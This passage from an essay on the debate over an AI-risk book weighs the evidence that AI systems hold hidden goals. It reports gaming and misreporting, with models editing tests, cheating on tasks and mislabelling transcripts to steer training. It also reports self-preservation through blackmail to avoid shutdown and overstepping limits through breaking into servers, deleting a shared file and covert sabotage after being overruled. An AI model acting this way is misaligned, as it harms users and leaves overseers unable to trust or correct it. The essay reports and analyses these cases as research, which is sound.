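Barnett and colleagues object that one could explain away anyone's good conduct this way. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. That is true of coworkers, but people trust them partly because they already know a lot about humans. The two sides disagree about whether AIs resemble humans in this respect.

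The actress comparison has a different weakness. She had a life and tastes of her own before she walked into the bar, whereas an AI starts as random numbers. Any drives it has must come from its training, much of which uses human text. Yudkowsky and Soares think that further training on hard tasks adds other drives, which is plausible. The comparison shows that an AI could imitate people without sharing their motives, but it gives little reason to think that the AI would acquire none of them.

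### Breeding for friendliness

Unlike natural selection, AI developers have a plan. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), published three years before the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that animal breeding would be a better analogy than natural selection. If people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expects they would get both, at least across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks that if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it would plausibly break down only very far beyond current human abilities.

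Dogs are the obvious example of selective breeding. As *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes, they have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves and respond strongly to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. But a superintelligent dog might still replace humanity with owners who would love it and play with it more than people ever could.

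The same essay questions whether fitness was ever the target. Selection favoured whatever worked in the environments where animals lived, so faulting humans for not donating to sperm banks is like faulting an AI for not maximising its reward signal in every conceivable situation. The correction is fair, but the worry remains, because developers do want their AIs to behave well in situations that training never included.

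When a critic raised Christiano's objection in a forum discussion of the book, a MIRI staff member gave a personal reply, warning that Yudkowsky and Soares might be lukewarm about it. A tiger is bright orange, but its prey are poor at telling orange from green, so the colour could evolve without giving the tiger away. A gazelle would badly misjudge how visible a tiger is. If developers select AIs for good behaviour in tests, traits that the tests can't detect are just as free to vary. Dog breeders at least start from a familiar animal that varies within limits, yet they couldn't produce the pugs and bulldogs they wanted without breathing problems.

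Pugs are an odd example of a hidden trait, since any breeder can hear their breathing problems. The tiger is a better example, but it shows only that an unseen trait can vary, not that it will probably be dangerous. The critic made the related point that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit their examples, which could make the stranger minds unlikely. Developers can also supply billions of examples, which no dog breeder can do. The staff member agreed that networks are biased toward simple patterns but doubted that this bias was strong enough to solve the problem.

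Christiano himself raises a more serious difficulty for breeding. He agrees with Yudkowsky that once AIs are capable enough, those with a very wide range of motives would do well in training, because doing well helps them keep their influence. Dogs are not known to behave well in order to deceive breeders, but with cleverer animals, breeding for friendliness would work only as long as breeders could tell real friendliness from pretence.

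Christiano also accepts something close to the asymmetry. He thinks an AI learns a good model of its environment more robustly than it learns a habit like being nice. His disagreement is largely about how much researchers can learn from experiments and failures before the stakes become too high, and he thinks they can learn a lot.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the argument would also apply to human descendants. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, posted on his blog Overcoming Bias the day the book came out, he points out that they will change too, through selection and culture. If we divide them into a small group, "us", and a much bigger one, "them", nobody can predict what the bigger group will want, and it will be able to kill the smaller one. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, he says, we should conclude that the bigger group will kill the smaller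 one, and prevent the bigger group from ever existing. Some people told him that AI is different because it might change faster, but he expects human culture to change values quickly as well.

A comment on Overcoming Bias, apparently by Yudkowsky, compares values to the design of an engine. Random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine, but knowledgeable changes by people who want it to work may not. Similarly, what people value can last if beings who love it choose to create others who love it too. Hanson answered that the book doesn't discuss knowledgeable changes, and asked whether they would be easier to make in human descendants than in AIs.

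Hanson's comparison neglects that human descendants start with human brains and values and change from there, while the AIs in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument never had human values. His reply to a commenter is harder to answer. The commenter suggested that the book denies only that people can predict the details of an AI's values, and Hanson replied that people who could predict the broad features could build AIs with broad features they liked.

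This would help only if broad features were enough. An observer of early humans might have correctly predicted that their descendants would still like sweet things, but sucralose gives them the sweetness without the energy. Whether broad features are enough for an AI depends on how much error in its motives is tolerable, which is the question Carlsmith raised.

### What one case can establish

Human evolution shows that the failure Yudkowsky and Soares describe is possible. Natural selection favoured reproduction but produced intelligent beings who mostly want other things, and for a very long time their behaviour gave little sign of it. People's use of contraception is evidence against the claim that training for a result must produce a mind that wants that result.

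Human evolution can't show how often a species' values diverge from what selection favored, because only one species on Earth has invented birth control and artificial sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares write that evolution would almost certainly turn out differently if it ran again from about the jellyfish stage. If human values depend so heavily on accidents, they are one outcome of a process that had no foresight, no concept of fitness to build on and no one to intervene when contraception appeared. AI developers have advantages in all three respects, though these may not be large enough.

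Yudkowsky and Soares caution against generic biological analogies because gradient descent differs so much from natural selection, and they recommend care even with narrow ones. On that advice, evolution is a good reason to look for hidden goals in AIs but a poor basis for estimating how likely they are.

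## The evidence from AI systems

Current AIs are the obvious place to look for the hidden goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Their online supplement lists many cases of AIs doing things their makers plainly didn't want, though these differ a lot in how much they reveal about goals.

### Rewritten tests, Sydney and users in crisis

Programmers check code with tests, which run the code and compare its results with the right answers. In February 2025, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding problems. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the supplement, quotes Anthropic's description of the cheating. The model usually wrote code that just returned the values the tests expected, but sometimes it edited the tests to match its faulty code. One user reported that it apologised when confronted, then went back to cheating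 in places harder to spot.

This closely resembles the barn painter example. Code that passes its tests normally works, unless the model has found some other way to pass them. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that Claude came to want code that passed tests because it was trained to write such code. They suggest that it also wanted to play a helpful character who would never cheat, and that the two desires conflicted. They say they aren't sure of this.

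A plainer explanation is that the developers scored code by whether it passed tests, which sometimes rewarded cheating by accident, and the model learned exactly what was rewarded. On either explanation, the developers didn't get the goal they intended. But if the plainer one is right, they could do better next time by scoring the work more carefully.

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, using a persona called "Sydney", told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that he was the only person it had ever loved, and tried to break up his marriage. Bing also insisted to a user who asked for *Avatar* showtimes that the year was still 2022, and became increasingly angry. Collier thinks Sydney resembled a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is hardly an alien mind. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that nobody knows whether Sydney was jealous, or whether it makes sense to call it an agent at all. The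 reply is fair, but it weakens Sydney as evidence for the book, because an AI with no goals can't have the wrong ones. Sydney mainly shows that Microsoft couldn't predict what its chatbot would say.

The supplement's longest case concerns chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. In one incident described in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, ChatGPT convinced a woman who had been managing her schizophrenia that she didn't have it and should stop taking her medication. Yudkowsky and Soares say they raise such cases because the behaviour continued while developers were trying to stop it, not because of the harm. In late April 2025, OpenAI told ChatGPT in its standing instructions to avoid flattery, but in July the writer Kaj Sotala could still easily get chatbots to encourage delusions.

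### Knowing what is right and caring about it

ChatGPT will readily explain that flattering a person who is losing touch with reality is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a man called John, who says the same thing and then tells his vulnerable friends that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe. They write that nobody should give John a lot of power, whatever his reasons. His answers show that he knows what is right, but not that he cares about it. The theoretical argument describes the same gap between knowledge and goals.

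Yudkowsky and Soares also consider another explanation. ChatGPT may know how to help a person in crisis when someone asks, but lose track of that knowledge six hours into a conversation. That would be a failure of ability and wouldn't support the asymmetry. One of their examples fits this explanation fairly well. After one chatbot had fed Allan Brooks's delusion, he escaped it partly by asking a second chatbot, which immediately identified the claims as baseless. Journalists then found that the second chatbot could fall into the same behaviour as the first.

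Cheating allows a cleaner test because researchers can state the rule at the start. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. One set had no rule against cheating, one told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and one listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no rule to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, where eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The rules against cheating made four models cheat more, and cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

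Explicit rules removed about three-quarters of the cheating. The models that stopped either hadn't realised the behaviour was forbidden or cared enough about instructions to comply. The rest cheated despite the rule, which is harder to explain as ignorance. Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted some cheating like this. Carlsmith thinks current AIs follow instructions fairly well but not perfectly, so he would probably have predicted both the drop and the remaining cheating. The result therefore gives little reason to favour either view.

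### Does good behaviour count?

Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment often count Sydney as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't count the scarcity of similar incidents since as a sign that it is easy. He doesn't object to using such incidents only as illustrations. But he argues that anyone who learns from bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations should also learn from good behaviour there. He thinks developers have produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to situations somewhat unlike training.

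Yudkowsky and Soares answer, as in their comparison with early humans, that sound goals can be distinguished from proxies only in unusual cases. Even in such cases, they give some good behaviour little weight. In 2024, researchers found that some Claude models sometimes resisted retraining that would have made them more harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence that the models were really harmless, because many proxies for harmlessness would lead to the same resistance.

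Suppose, for illustration, that an AI with sound goals behaves well in 99% of unusual situations, and an AI with brittle proxies in 90%. A failure is then ten times as likely from the brittle AI (10% against 1%), but a success is only 1.1 times as likely from the sound AI (99% against 90%), so it takes about 24 successes to cancel one failure. Failures deserve more attention than successes, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but successes are still evidence. If they weren't, both AIs would succeed equally often, and failures wouldn't be evidence either. In ordinary conversations, where both AIs behave well almost every time, successes show almost nothing.

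The numbers depend on the assumptions that each unusual situation is a separate trial and that a superintelligence would face roughly similar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares deny the second assumption, warning that lessons from language models may not transfer to superintelligence, especially if AIs start to modify themselves or a new kind of algorithm replaces today's. But that warning applies to evidence of Claude's cheating as much as to evidence of its good behaviour.

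Carlsmith also points out that AIs behaving badly have so far mostly pursued goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task, staying helpful or avoiding shutdown. He hasn't yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue for a truly strange goal, though he says this could change fast. The supplement's list of odd behaviour includes a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats. Protecting players is a recognisable goal, but the players didn't want to be boxed in. Recognisable goals are therefore not necessarily safe, although they are easier to notice and train against.

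### Known fixes and old conclusions

Collier also objects that the book uses Sydney without mentioning that developers had since largely fixed that kind of open hostility. When she wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such hostility was extremely rare. She agrees that the fixes may not work on more capable systems. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that researchers haven't solved alignment for current models, and cites chatbots that feed delusions, models that quietly disable tests, and a version of xAI's chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". But Collier had claimed only that developers had a reasonably good remedy for one kind of failure.

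The supplement discusses fixes more directly than the book does. Yudkowsky and Soares expected companies to find ways to make chatbots feed delusions less often. OpenAI reported that on prompts designed to elicit flattery, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such training addresses the cause, and predict that new failures will replace the ones developers suppress.

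This prediction is hard to test because it allows for both success and failure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, provides some evidence. Anthropic had made substantial progress on earlier tests in which models blackmailed people to avoid shutdown, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, no longer did so. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it blackmailed someone in about 7% of runs. Part of the improvement therefore seems to have depended on the model recognising the test, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Most of the improvement remained even with those signs suppressed, which fits Collier's view better.

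The same study describes four new kinds of failure, including covert sabotage and help with fraud. These also resemble whack-a-mole, but the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some. Both sides would have expected such a search to succeed.

Collier's complaint that the conclusion is old is more serious. The book argues that AIs will have strange values partly because companies grow them rather than craft them. But Collier writes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to craft AIs by hand. She says his reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. If that were still the reason, how companies train today's models would hardly matter.

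*Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes the history, saying the old argument was that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand or design a process that would arrive at them. It quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he used to worry about near misses, such as an AI that valued love and happiness but not music or freedom, but now thinks the technology is too crude for a near miss. He expects an AI to get parts of the goal roughly right in training, then end up somewhere very different when it pursues them outside training.

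Yudkowsky reached this conclusion well before language models existed, so their failures can't be what originally persuaded him, and readers have some reason to ask which results would have changed his mind. But there is nothing wrong with supporting a conclusion in two ways, and current AIs still provide evidence that doesn't depend on how he came to his view.

### One try or many?

Collier also thinks that, without a sudden jump in ability, developers can learn from each generation of AIs before building the next. After reading an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. *Contra Collier on IABIED* defends him by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid that people have only one chance to deflect, however much they may have learned from building earlier spacecraft. Developers might learn something from a weaker AI that tries to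 take over and fails, but not what it is like to deal with an AI that could succeed. A weak AI may not even consider a takeover, because the idea is useless to it.

In the comments, Collier answered that there may be a wide range of capability levels at which AIs surpass human experts but still can't take over the world alone. She also asked why studying Claude wouldn't help contain the dangerous AI in the book's story, if that AI only does more intensely what Claude already does. She claims only that gradual progress means things might go well, and that the book fails to show they can't.

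Developers could succeed on a single irreversible attempt if the earlier systems are enough like the last one. The asteroid comparison therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which is about how much developers can learn from weaker AIs. A sudden jump in capabilities would make those lessons less useful, as Soares argued in his account of the sharp left turn. So would an AI that behaved well only until it was strong enough not to. If neither happens, progress on today's failures should help somewhat with later systems.

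### Cheating rates in 2026

AIs have become far more capable since the book came out, and their cheating has become more elaborate. This cheating, usually called "reward hacking", means getting a high score without doing the intended work. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks.

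In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*, in Chinese). The institute said cheating depended largely on how developers trained a model, not just on its ability, and didn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

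A broader comparison followed in December. The security company Gray Swan gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

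| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are near the top of this table, so greater ability doesn't inevitably bring more cheating. Two Google models differ by more than fifty percentage points, which supports the UK institute's view that training matters a great deal. Collier would have expected developers to make this sort of progress. Yudkowsky and Soares can say they expected it too, since cheating is a visible symptom that annoys customers. Their predictions would differ from Collier's only for situations that developers hadn't trained for. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the low rates don't just reflect memorised answers,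 but developers know to worry about tasks of this kind.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, made a larger change to the situation by letting agents see a record of one another's work. Across 17 experiments with six frontier models, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

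Most agents copied even cheats that the record marked as rejected. An agent might reasonably take a successful cheat as a sign that the user allows it, but that doesn't explain copying rejected ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted that good behaviour could be this fragile. Carlsmith's claim that good behaviour carries over fairly well would suggest smaller effects, although he never claimed that it carries over perfectly. These agents were only trying to pass tests, so the results don't affect his further argument that an AI can misbehave in many ways without seizing power.

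### Must a capable AI want anything?

All of this assumes that AIs want something. *Book Review*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, says that the book never establishes this. The book's example is a robotaxi that learns to plan its own route through any city. The reviewer grants that this is more useful than memorised directions, but sees no reason to call it wanting. A navigation system finds a way round a closed road, and a chess program defends its queen, because each is designed to produce that output from that input, and neither has to care about being shut down.

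This disagreement is partly about words. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers toward it, whatever the underlying mechanism, so in their sense a chess program wants to win. The reviewer's objection is stronger against the next step in their argument, from steering within a task to having goals that an AI would protect against its operators.

In 2026, the reviewer added a preface about a result from Lynch and colleagues that might count against the objection. An AI grading transcripts changed its verdicts depending on which verdict would lead to punishment, which here means training future models not to behave that way.

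The graders read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help maintain a system for surveilling citizens. They had to label whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers changed only what they told the graders about how the labels would be used. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts when a "non-compliant" label would help train refusals out of future models, and in 3.3% when a "compliant" label would do so. Some graders wrote in their reasoning that the accurate label would teach future models to obey harmful orders.

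The reviewer calls this a gesture towards a goal, which seems about right. The grader's answer depended on what would happen after the task was over, and a system that only sorted transcripts wouldn't behave like that. The result therefore favours Yudkowsky and Soares over the original review, but less clearly over Carlsmith. The grader was protecting refusals to do harm, a recognisable aim close to one Anthropic had trained for, but it did so by giving false answers and interfering with training, which Anthropic's published principles for Claude forbid.

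Rates were much lower for other companies' models, ranging from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. That may be partly because the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models hold strongly. Opus 4.8's preference was also easy to override. When the instructions said that even an ethical refusal counted as non-compliance, it gave the correct label in 92.2% of attempts. With the original instructions and an explicit option to decline, it still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts. This is less persistence than the book expects from an AI able to cure ageing.

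A reader of the review suggested a stronger example, which *Your AIs don't do what you want* recounts. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers. Lynch and colleagues also found persistence in a simulated research lab. After its superiors overruled its objection to an experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did something similar once, and the ten other models never did in 200 runs, though many of them intervened openly. The researchers had developed the scenario partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it often suspected a test, so the exact rates mean little. Still, if the ability to do hard tasks were enough to produce this kind of wanting, the other models would probably have shown more of it.
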